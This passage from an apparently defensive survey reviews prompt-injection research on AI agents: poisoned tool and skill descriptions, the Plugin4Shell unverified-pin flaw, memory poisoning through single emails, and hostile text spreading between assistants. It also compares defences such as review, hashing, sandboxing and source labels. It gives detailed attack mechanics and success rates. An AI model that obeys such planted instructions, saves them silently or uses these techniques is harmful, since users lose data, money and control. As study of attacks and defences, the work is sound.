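Public marketplaces contain many skills that would allow this. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit called Semia, which found a critical risk in more than half of 13,728 marketplace skills. In a sample of 541 that experts labelled by hand, 301 had at least one critical risk. The risks include dependencies that nobody can verify and dormant hostile content. Because they also include careless design, such as failing to ask a human for approval, the audit counts openings for attackers rather than attacks.

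### How often agents obey poisoned tool descriptions

To measure tool poisoning on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gave the agent a harmless request. An attack counted as a success only if the agent tried to carry out the harmful action with a genuine tool, so calling the poisoned tool instead counted as a failure.

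Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off had the lowest, at 5.1%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile text and done what the user asked. Few attacks failed because a model recognised them. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

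Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates describe 2025, but the pattern among the attacks is more likely to last. Attacks that changed one value in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent take a separate, unrelated action succeeded 36.7% or 26.7% of the time, depending on how the description triggered them. A call with one wrong value closely resembles the call the user asked for, so the model is less likely to reject it.

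The team also moved attacks from an older benchmark, which had placed them in tool results, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. Borrowed attacks don't always fail, since Sakib's team later found that some models obeyed the same hostile text far more often in a description than in a tool result. But a developer who tests descriptions only with attacks designed for another channel may wrongly conclude that an agent is safe.

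### Skills and the problem of legitimate instructions

Schmotz and colleagues tested how agents respond when an otherwise ordinary skill contains one hostile instruction. Their benchmark has 202 pairs of a hostile instruction and a user task, spread over 23 skills. In 76 pairs the harm is obvious, such as deleting a user's files. In the other 126 it depends on context. For example, an instruction to back up documents to an outside server is sensible if the company runs that server but data theft if it doesn't.

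Success rates for the obvious attacks ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 15.9%. Position within the file mattered a lot. When the team tried each of 36 attacks at five different places in the skill, GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9% of them at least once, compared with 18.3% for single attempts on a somewhat larger set. These models are about a year old, and the benchmark's attacks weren't tailored to one model and one task, as a real attacker's could be.

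The context-dependent attacks succeeded between 41.0% and 79.0% of the time when the agent had no relevant policy. Those figures are hard to interpret, because an agent with no policy can't know whether the backup server is legitimate. The team therefore repeated the tests with a rule in the system prompt that either forbade or permitted the action. It also added one hostile sentence to the skill's short description. The table shows how often three models, on average, carried out the instruction.

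| Rule in the system prompt | Hostile text in the skill's body only | Hostile text in the body and the short description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action permitted | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Forbidding the action helped, but one sentence in the short description almost cancelled the benefit. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description makes the hostile step look like part of the skill's normal behaviour before the model considers the warning. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but the effect is large enough to justify examining the short description most closely.

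The bottom row of the table shows that the models carried out a permitted action only 43.1% of the time, so they often disregarded explicit approval as well. With the extra sentence in the description, the gap between how often they carried out permitted and forbidden actions shrank to 6.4 percentage points, which means the organisation's own rules barely affected what the agents did.

Moving the harmful part of an attack from the skill's text into a script that the skill told the agent to run raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. In many cases, the model ran the script without reading it.

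### The same model in different harnesses

A model's robustness also depends on the harness, the software that controls how a skill reaches the model and what the agent can do next. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests nine combinations of harness and model. Its 155 cases are built from 47 tasks and cover six risk domains. In every case, the user's request is benign, and the hostile material is in the skill or in accompanying files, such as helper scripts, configuration files, stored notes and reference documents.

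For each case, the team wrote a program that checks what the run left behind. It might look for leaked data in a finished document or a false entry in a memory file. The agent's account of what it did doesn't affect the score.

| Harness | Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
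| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

With 155 cases, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was clearly the most robust combination. It also completed the second-highest share of tasks, so its low attack success rate doesn't come from incompetence. GLM-5.1 was much easier to attack in Codex than in Claude Code, although it completed about the same share of tasks in both. For MiniMax-M2.7, the harness made almost no difference. The team ran Opus 4.6 only in Claude Code, so it's unclear how much of its robustness came from the harness.

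Success rates also varied by type of risk. On average, attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time when they relied on misleading context, such as false examples or reference material, and 49.3% when they aimed to make the agent exceed its authority. Attacks that relied on a compromised program or runtime environment succeeded only 19.2% of the time. Jin and colleagues think that current agents are more cautious about changes to running software than about what they read in documents.

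The attacks also interfered with the user's work. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. But some attacks succeeded in runs that completed the whole task, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Zhuang and colleagues compared harnesses more directly, using 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. They tested several models in a minimal loop with basic tools and again in a full harness, with the same tasks and sandbox. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, moving from the minimal loop to Claude Code raised the number of successful attacks from 17 to 33 and the number of attacks the agent blocked from 30 to 56.

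Both numbers could rise because the agent encountered more of the attacks. In the minimal loop, 39 of Sonnet's 91 runs contained no evidence of an attack, while in Claude Code none did. Among the runs where the agent either carried out the attack or blocked it, the success rate hardly changed:

- Minimal loop: 17 / (17 + 30) = 36%
- Claude Code: 33 / (33 + 56) = 37%

For Claude Haiku, the number of successful attacks rose from 27 to 72, while the same ratio was 96% in both settings. The Haiku comparison is less reliable because 56 of its runs in the minimal loop were inconclusive. The calculation also assumes that runs with no evidence of an attack never reached the hostile step, but in some of them the agent may have avoided it without saying so. Still, the most likely explanation is that Claude Code made these models better at following skills, including the hostile parts. Attacks on an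 agent may therefore succeed more often when its developer improves the harness.

### Which defence stops which attack

Tool and skill descriptions usually exist before the task begins, so people can check them in advance, unlike an email that arrives halfway through. Five defences use this opportunity, and each addresses different threat models.

| Defence | Hostile from the start | Changed after approval | Harmless text, hostile content fetched later |
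|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Catches some | Only if every new version gets a review | Can flag the link, but can't check future content |
| Signing | No | Only if the attacker lacks the publisher's key | No |
| Pinning to a hash | No | Yes, if the harness verifies the pin | Only if the fetched content has its own pin |
| Renewed approval | No | Only if the user spots the problem | No |
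| Limits on what a skill may run | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Can block the fetch or reduce the damage |

### Review before listing

A marketplace can examine a skill or tool before offering it to users. Zhuang and colleagues tested several scanners on 91 malicious and 50 harmless skill packages from their benchmark. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the malicious packages. Antivirus engines look for known files and code patterns, but these attacks consist mostly of plausible instructions. A rule-based scanner from Cisco found 26 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones. The best earlier scanner, which used a language model as a judge, found 50 and wrongly flagged 4.

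The team's own judge, GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt the team wrote for the task, found 80 of the 91 attacks and raised 2 false alarms. That result is encouraging, but the team also constructed 81 of those attacks, so the judge may do worse on attacks written by other people.

False alarms are less of a problem here than for a filter that screens every tool result, because a marketplace needs to check each version only once. Suppose that it receives 10,000 skills, of which 100 are hostile, and uses a judge with the same error rates:

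- Hostile skills caught: 100 × 80/91 ≈ 88
- Harmless skills flagged: 9,900 × 2/50 = 396

Human reviewers could examine those 484 skills, but about 12 hostile skills would still get through, and a single popular one can do a lot of harm. In an earlier experiment, AIR planted a malicious skill that spread until the company controlled more than 26,000 agents.

Reviewers can't judge some skills without knowing which actions are allowed. Schmotz and colleagues also tested language models as reviewers. The models approved between 88% and 99% of clean skills and caught most of the poisoned ones, but most models still rejected a skill after the team supplied a policy that explicitly permitted the suspicious action. A public marketplace has an even harder task because it doesn't know which backup servers each customer has approved, whereas a company that reviews skills for its own staff knows or can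 find out.

Marketplace review also doesn't protect people who install skills from code repositories, shared folders or forum posts, but users can run a scanner themselves. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced one for MCP tools ten days after the company's first warning. The scanner checks for poisoned descriptions and descriptions that change after approval.

### Signatures, hashes and renewed approval

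A publisher signs a text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence that the text is safe, because a hostile publisher can sign a malicious description, and later a worse one, and both will pass.

Signing protects against outsiders. An attacker who takes over a skill's repository but lacks the publisher's key can't produce a valid new version, as long as the harness accepts only the original key. This protection fails if the publisher keeps the key in the compromised account. A marketplace can also sign each version it reviews, which proves that the user received the reviewed version but doesn't make the review itself any more reliable.

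A *cryptographic hash* is a short value that a program computes from a text or file. Changing a single character produces a different value, and with a secure hash function it is practically impossible to construct another text with the same one. To pin a description, the harness stores the hash of the approved text m₀:

p = H(m₀)

Each time it loads the description, it computes the hash of the current text mₜ and continues only if

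H(mₜ) = p

Invariant Labs recommended pinning tool descriptions in its April 2025 warning. A pin blocks any change, including one that the original publisher has validly signed. SafeHarness protects against the same changes because its harness signs the tool descriptions itself.

A pin preserves whatever description the user approved, even a hostile one. It also covers only what was hashed, so a pin on a skill's main file would miss a change to one of its scripts. For a tool on a remote server, the user's harness can pin the description but not the program behind it, so the publisher can still change what the tool does or returns. Content that a skill fetches later needs its own pin, which isn't practical for a page that is meant to change.

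Refusing all updates would leave users with old security flaws, so when a pinned text changes, the harness can show the user the new version and ask for approval again. This works only if users see the text that the model will read and understand what it would do. Cursor's dialog in 2025 did not meet the first condition, and Invariant Labs advised developers to display full descriptions. Even with a good display, people who approve dozens of harmless updates are likely to stop reading them. Showing only the lines that changed would help, as would having one trained person in each organisation review the updates.

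### A pin that nobody verified

In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four of the most widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four install plugins, bundles that can include skills and tools. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version of its code by recording that version's hash, a 40-character identifier.

The agents read the pin and requested the matching version, but they never checked that they received the code they had requested. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had successfully installed the pinned version. The user didn't have to click on anything, only to have a reviewed, correctly pinned plugin from a trusted marketplace.

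As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the fix takes one line of code, which compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27 and found the following:

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor's pages show |
|---|---|---|
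| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released on June 16, with no mention of the fix in the release notes |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No entry about verifying the installed version |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

The fix in version 2.1.179 was unannounced, so administrators who read release notes to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to install it quickly. Digital Matters also found no public advisory from any of the four vendors.

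AIR points out that marketplaces can't solve the problem alone, because the agent does the installing. Even if a marketplace reviews every plugin carefully and records every pin correctly, its users are still exposed if the agent doesn't compare the code it installs with the pin. Buyers can't tell from a product's documentation whether it makes that comparison. GitHub's documentation, for example, described pinned installations as immune to this kind of change. A more reliable check is to offer the agent altered code under a valid pin in a test environment and see whether it refuses to install it.

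The state of Copilot's pins matters more since GitHub introduced a control for businesses in November 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, administrators can now require that skills, MCP servers and other Copilot extensions come only through plugins. A company that does this has one route to review instead of several, but it depends more on that route being safe.

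### Limits on what a skill may run

Review, signing, pinning and renewed approval all control which text enters the agent's context. A harness can also limit what happens afterwards, for example by running a skill's scripts in a sandbox with no network access and only the files they need. A skill that formats slides doesn't need to contact an outside server, and blocking its network access prevents it from fetching hostile content later or sending documents to an attacker, regardless of who wrote it or when it changed. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default and giving each one only the permissions it needs. Their finding that models often run scripts without reading them supports using limits that don't rely on the model's judgement.

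Direct evidence is more limited. On the 60-case subset of SkillSafetyBench, Jin and colleagues tested guardrails that check Claude Code's tool calls as it works. The guardrails blocked several risky calls but did not lower the overall attack success rate. A written safety policy for Codex did lower the attack success rate, but Codex also completed fewer tasks. The study shows that blocking some dangerous calls isn't enough if an attack can succeed through calls that the rules allow. It was small and tested only one configuration of each defence, so stricter limits could still work.

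Limits on a skill's scripts also don't apply to its text. If the text contains a hostile instruction, the model can follow it using the agent's own tools. Restricting the adding tool in Invariant Labs' experiment would not have stopped the attack, because the tool never used any powers of its own. Stopping that attack requires limits on the whole agent for each task, and even those have to leave the payment tool available when the task is to pay an invoice.

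## Inherited context: memory, history, standing files and messages from other agents

Tool and skill descriptions come from outside developers, but an agent also relies on text from its own earlier work and from other agents. This *inherited context* includes previous turns of the conversation, saved memories, standing instruction files, and messages from other agents. A filter may have checked an email or web page when it arrived, but the agent can keep using what it took from that source for weeks without checking it again.

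### Four ways content outlives its check

| Route | Who can write to it | Who reads it later | Where the record of the source disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, every tool, and any program that submits the history | The same agent, at every later step | When the harness summarises old turns |
| Long-term memory | The agent or a separate memory program, based on anything the agent has read | The same agent in later sessions, and other users' agents if they share the memory | When an email or page becomes a short note |
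| Standing instruction files | Anyone who can edit the project's files, often including the agent | Every agent that starts work on the project | When the harness loads the file as instructions |
| Messages between agents | The sending agent, and anyone who has influenced it | The receiving agent | When the sender condenses what it read, or the harness delivers the message as if the user had typed it |

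If an application stores the conversation history in the user's browser, the user can edit it before it goes back to the model, for example by adding replies that the model never gave. Forged records like these made the agents in the CIBER study more likely to carry out harmful requests.

Long conversations also lose the record of who wrote what when the harness replaces old turns with a summary, a step called *compaction*. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions for this step typically don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The summary can then include a stranger's claim alongside the user's own words without marking which is which.

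Dash and colleagues identify four events that cause an agent to save something to long-term memory: compaction, an explicit instruction to remember it, a standing rule in the system prompt to save useful information, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. Hostile text needs to contain a command only when the attacker relies on an explicit instruction. In the other three cases, the model selects what to keep, so a false statement can get into memory just by looking useful.

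Standing instruction files tell an agent how to work on a project, such as which tests to run. According to *AgentWorm* (2026), the open-source personal agent OpenClaw loads one such file, AGENTS.md, into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the model does not recheck whether the file's instructions are legitimate. OpenClaw also keeps the user's profile and the agent's memory in plain text files, and the agent can edit its own files. A bad edit to AGENTS.md therefore has the authority of the system prompt in every later session until someone removes it.

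An agent that receives a message from another agent sees only the message, not the emails or web pages that influenced the sender. The problem is worse when the two agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the receiving organisation can then neither see nor control the path a hostile instruction took.

### Names and labels that reach the context

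Programmers sometimes put text into the context without considering that a model might follow it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Four of them concern text that the developers had treated as neutral information:

- descriptive data about a Slack channel, which OpenClaw added to the system prompt;
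- headers from Sentry, a service that logs software errors;
- the names of linked resources, which OpenClaw displayed as part of the agent's memory;
- parts of file paths.

Anyone who can name a folder or describe a channel may be able to influence the agent. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the context, but Suwansathit and colleagues still consider them important because an agent under an attacker's influence can request harmful actions through tools it has permission to use.

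A separate advisory concerns the messages that OpenClaw lets one agent session send to another. Model providers require user and assistant turns to alternate, so OpenClaw stored these messages under the user's role and kept no record that another agent had sent them. An attacker who influenced one session could therefore send what looked like user instructions to every session that session could reach.

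The fix keeps the user's role but adds a field that records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. When OpenClaw rebuilds the context, it now puts a short label before messages from other sessions, and it leaves those messages out when it creates memories. The label helps only if the model acts on it, whereas ordinary code enforces the exclusion from memory. Suwansathit and colleagues don't measure how often either change stops an attack.

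### Why models act on inherited context

A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context. If the history contains a turn where the assistant carried out a certain kind of request, the model becomes more likely to do so again. A saved record of a past task can have the same effect in a new conversation. When Dash and colleagues put false records of successful tasks in material that two personal agents read, OpenClaw saved the attacker's procedure in 31.7% of tests and Hermes in 73.3%.

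As with skills, a filter can't simply remove every instruction from memory, because much of what users want an agent to remember consists of preferences and instructions.

A small firm's agent might check invoices against the supplier's bank details saved in its memory. If an earlier fraudulent email caused the agent to save the thief's account as the supplier's, the agent will approve the false invoice and flag the genuine one.

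One successful write can also affect many sessions. Suppose that w is the chance that an agent saves a hostile entry, r the chance that it retrieves the entry in a later session, and u the chance that it acts on the entry once retrieved. If r and u stay constant, the expected number of affected sessions among the next n is

E = n × w × r × u

With w = 50%, r = 60% and u = 25%, an attacker who writes once can expect to affect 7.5 of the next 100 sessions. Without memory, the same text could affect only the session in which the agent read it.

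### Experiments on memory poisoning

Early research assumed attackers had more access than a stranger usually would. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) used only ordinary queries, but the attacker had to interact with the agent over several turns.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives the assistant. The researchers paired ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with 700 false memories, of which 500 concerned the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 concerned actions, such as where to send files. They measured separately whether the assistant saved the false memory, retrieved it in a later conversation, and then did what the attacker wanted. For the last two measurements,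 they placed false memories in the assistant's memory themselves, because some models saved too few to test.

The table gives the results for memories about actions. The first column covers assistants that decide for themselves what to save, and the other two cover later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
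| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Sonnet 4.6 differed from the other models mainly in that it rarely saved these memories. Once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it more often than not. It was much less cautious about false preferences and saved 64.2% of them. Across all three steps combined, the attacks succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks when they targeted actions and 41.0% to 73.9% when they targeted preferences, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

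The harness also had a large effect. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the team presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. The researchers also took attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried 25 on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These results confirm that real products are vulnerable, but because the attacks were preselected, they don't indicate how often a new attack would succeed.

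*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. The attacker sent one email, which arrived among harmless messages on a real mail server, and got no feedback. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no hint of it in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session. It succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. The second result is a reason not to rely on Sonnet's 6.5% in the other study, because the two studies used different attacks, harnesses and false memories, and a model that resists one combination may not resist another.

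Zhang and colleagues also describe why users may not notice. Personal agents often check the inbox on a schedule while the user is away, and notify the user only if something meets a preset condition. Few users read their agent's memory files afterwards.

### How the design of memory changes the risk

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 attack cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the hostile content in 34.3% of cases and Hermes in 66.7%. When the content was in memory, it influenced a later session 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

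Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from the harness. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the model starts a search. The features that help Hermes remember more also make it easier to attack. Many of the tests gave the agent the hostile text directly, labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent find it with a tool, so attack success rates in ordinary use could differ.

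In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems over longer periods. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions and attacked each sequence only once, by adding hostile text to one tool result in the first session. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column of the table shows the results after they tuned the attack to each memory system.

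| Memory system | Stored the hostile text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by a tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the text and differed from each other mostly at retrieval. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short facts extracted from that record, which often omitted the hostile part. Mem0 stores only extracted facts, so it sometimes did not store the attack at all.

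The harm fell unevenly across sequences, which the averages don't show. In Letta, the untuned attack changed the agent's behaviour in 16.7% of sequences and affected 15.3% of all later tasks. Unless the affected sequences were unusually long, the attack must have affected most of the later tasks in each of them. A user of such a system would probably see either no effect or a persistent one.

The hostile text could also multiply, because an agent that acted on a poisoned memory could save a record of its actions, which became another poisoned memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. Their tuned attacks produced more copies and succeeded more often, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

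Harmless memories weakened the attack. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks covered several fields, the hostile text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system and none on Letta. Even then, the attack on Memora worked at least once in 45.2% of sequences, and one success is enough for a fraudulent payment.

### Spread from one assistant to another

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether a hostile text could travel between assistants that never communicate directly. The study simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, at work and at home. Each person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own private memory. The assistants read and wrote files only when their users asked, and people passed those files to each other. At the start, the hostile text existed only in one file.

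The first assistant to adopt the attacker's goal counts as hop 1, an assistant that adopts it from the first one's files counts as hop 2, and so on. Every group ran twice with each model.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
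| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability p that a chain continues from one hop to the next. The share of runs that reach hop h is then

S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the probability p that a chain survived each hop was 0.71, so the number of surviving chains halved about every two hops. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, p was 0.98, so chains rarely died out.

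The main attack depended on infected assistants sending their files to a server run by the attacker, which restored the hostile text before returning the files. Without the server, the text degraded as each assistant paraphrased it. OpenClaw allows such connections by default, but a list of approved destinations would block them. The attack was also expensive to develop. The team ran 4,002 trial jobs to find a version that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna, and stopped searching for one on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

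Shared files make an outbreak hard to end because, even after its memory is reset, an assistant can pick up the hostile text again from another infected file. In a larger simulation with 30 assistants, one file went on infecting new readers for 41 time steps. The most infectious 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmission. Screening the most widely shared files first could therefore prevent much of the spread with a fraction of the work needed to screen everything.

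Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reported less alarming results in *Mind Viruses*. They placed one compromised agent in a team of six coding agents and let it send direct messages promoting an ideology. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more easily. A brief warning in the system prompt gave almost complete protection.

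These agents faced open persuasion, which is easier to recognise than a plausible instruction in a colleague's report. A warning may also work only against attackers who don't know about it, and Pulipaka's team tested what happens when they do.

### Checks before the agent saves something

The simplest check is to warn the assistant in the system prompt not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the wording of such a warning. They also combined a simpler warning with markers around untrusted text. The table shows how often assistants saved false preferences.

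| Model | No defence | Improved warning, original attack | Improved warning, adaptive attack | Simple warning and markers, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

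The improved warning appeared to stop the original attack almost completely, but the adaptive attack brought Kimi's rate back up to 64.6%. Markers worked much better on Kimi and much worse on DeepSeek, so developers have to test each defence on the model it will protect. The improved warning barely affected ordinary use, since the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

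In some products, a separate program, rather than the main model, reads the conversation and decides what to keep in memory. With this arrangement and no warning, every model's rate also fell, from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Sonnet 4.6. However, these programs often run after the conversation, when the agent may already have acted on the hostile text.

Filters built to detect prompt injection did poorly in Dash and colleagues' tests. PromptArmor had near-perfect results on AgentDojo but detected only 67.7% of memory attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. DataFilter detected 23.0% of memory attacks and raised false alarms on 53.3% of harmless texts. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks made it slightly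 worse.

These filters examined the incoming text. It is easier to check the proposed memory, because the check is whether the user asked for it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that a general-purpose classifier given this task flagged every infected memory from the study's main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. At that rate, an assistant would often refuse to remember legitimate preferences or bother its user with questions about them.

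A careful check can miss hostile entries that look harmless on their own. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks worked fairly well against plainly corrupted entries but failed much more often against entries that do harm only in combination with others or when a later situation triggers them. Defending against these attacks requires a second check when the agent retrieves the entries together.

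### Recording the source and an expiry date

A memory system could store the origin of each entry alongside its text. An agent could then use a supplier's account number if it came from the user or the accounting system, and ignore one that came from an email. Dash and colleagues propose this, and also suggest quarantining entries from untrusted sources and using rules to keep untrusted text out of summaries. Suwansathit and colleagues would go further and label the source of every piece of text that enters the context. Neither proposal has measured results. The source field in OpenClaw's fix for messages between sessions is a small working example of source labeling.

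A label showing where text came from is useful only if it stays accurate when an agent rewrites the text. If an agent combines the user's instructions and a stranger's email into one note and labels the note as the user's, the label makes any attack in the email more convincing. A safe system would have to treat the whole note as no more trustworthy than the email.

Expiry dates would limit how long a bad memory entry could do harm, though none of these studies tests them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the value of expiry dates would depend on the memory system. On four of the five systems, the attack's effect faded without any expiry rule. In Letta, which keeps a core memory permanently in the context, the attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Expiry would do little against an attacker who needs only one payment soon after the false entry, and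 it would also make the agent forget legitimate preferences.

### Separate memories

A harness can give each user or type of task its own memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory may be more durable than general-purpose filtering. *ZoneClaw* (2026) applies the approach to OpenClaw-style agents by dividing their memory into zones.

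Giving each user a separate memory prevents one person's entries from directly influencing another person's agent. Hostile text can still travel in shared files, as it did in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* study, where every assistant had a private memory.

Separating memory by task would probably prevent only a minority of attacks. In Pulipaka's experiments, assistants retrieved false memories about actions for at least 94% of related requests but for at most 18% of unrelated ones. For example, a false account number saved while paying one invoice causes harm when the agent pays the next, and both tasks would share the same memory. Separation also prevents the agent from using what it learned in one kind of work to help with another.

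### Rebuilding history from the server's records

An application that accepts the whole conversation history from its caller also accepts any forged turns in it. The server can instead keep its own record of the conversation and take only the new message from the caller. If a service avoids storing conversations for privacy reasons, it can sign each turn with a secret key and reject any history whose signatures don't match.

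Either method should stop forged turns completely, as long as attackers can't reach the server's records or key. That follows from how the methods work, but no study discussed here tests them in an agent. An attacker who can't forge history can still make the same request directly, which worked more than half the time in CIBER's tests. The methods also don't protect against hostile text that the agent actually read, because an accurate record will include it.

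### Fresh authorisation for delegated actions

Suppose one of the firm's agents reads email and another makes payments. The email agent tells the payment agent that the owner has approved an invoice. If the payment agent accepts this, anyone who can deceive the email agent can also spend the firm's money. Under fresh authorisation, the payment agent treats the message as an unverified claim and either asks the owner or checks a rule that the email agent can't edit.

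Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single checkpoint that considers who started a request, which command it would run and with what details. They point to an attack on OpenClaw that combined three flaws in different components and gave the attacker full control of the user's computer. Each component handled trust separately, and no single check covered the whole path. The checkpoint has no published test results. Its main drawback would be interruptions, which a firm could reduce by approving regular suppliers in advance, provided it stores their account numbers where no agent can change them.

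## Observations from the environment

A poisoned memory usually begins as something the agent read while working. An agent's *observations* are everything it perceives during a task, including web pages, emails, files, tool results, error messages, screenshots and, in robots, camera images. Strangers write much of this material, and unlike with a skill, nobody can review it in advance.

An agent can't ignore observations, because its task depends on them. An assistant that summarises an inbox has to read it, and one that looks for the cheapest flight has to rely on some of the prices it finds. A useful agent also changes its plans in response to observations, for example by looking for another flight when one is sold out.

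### Instructions, claims and situations

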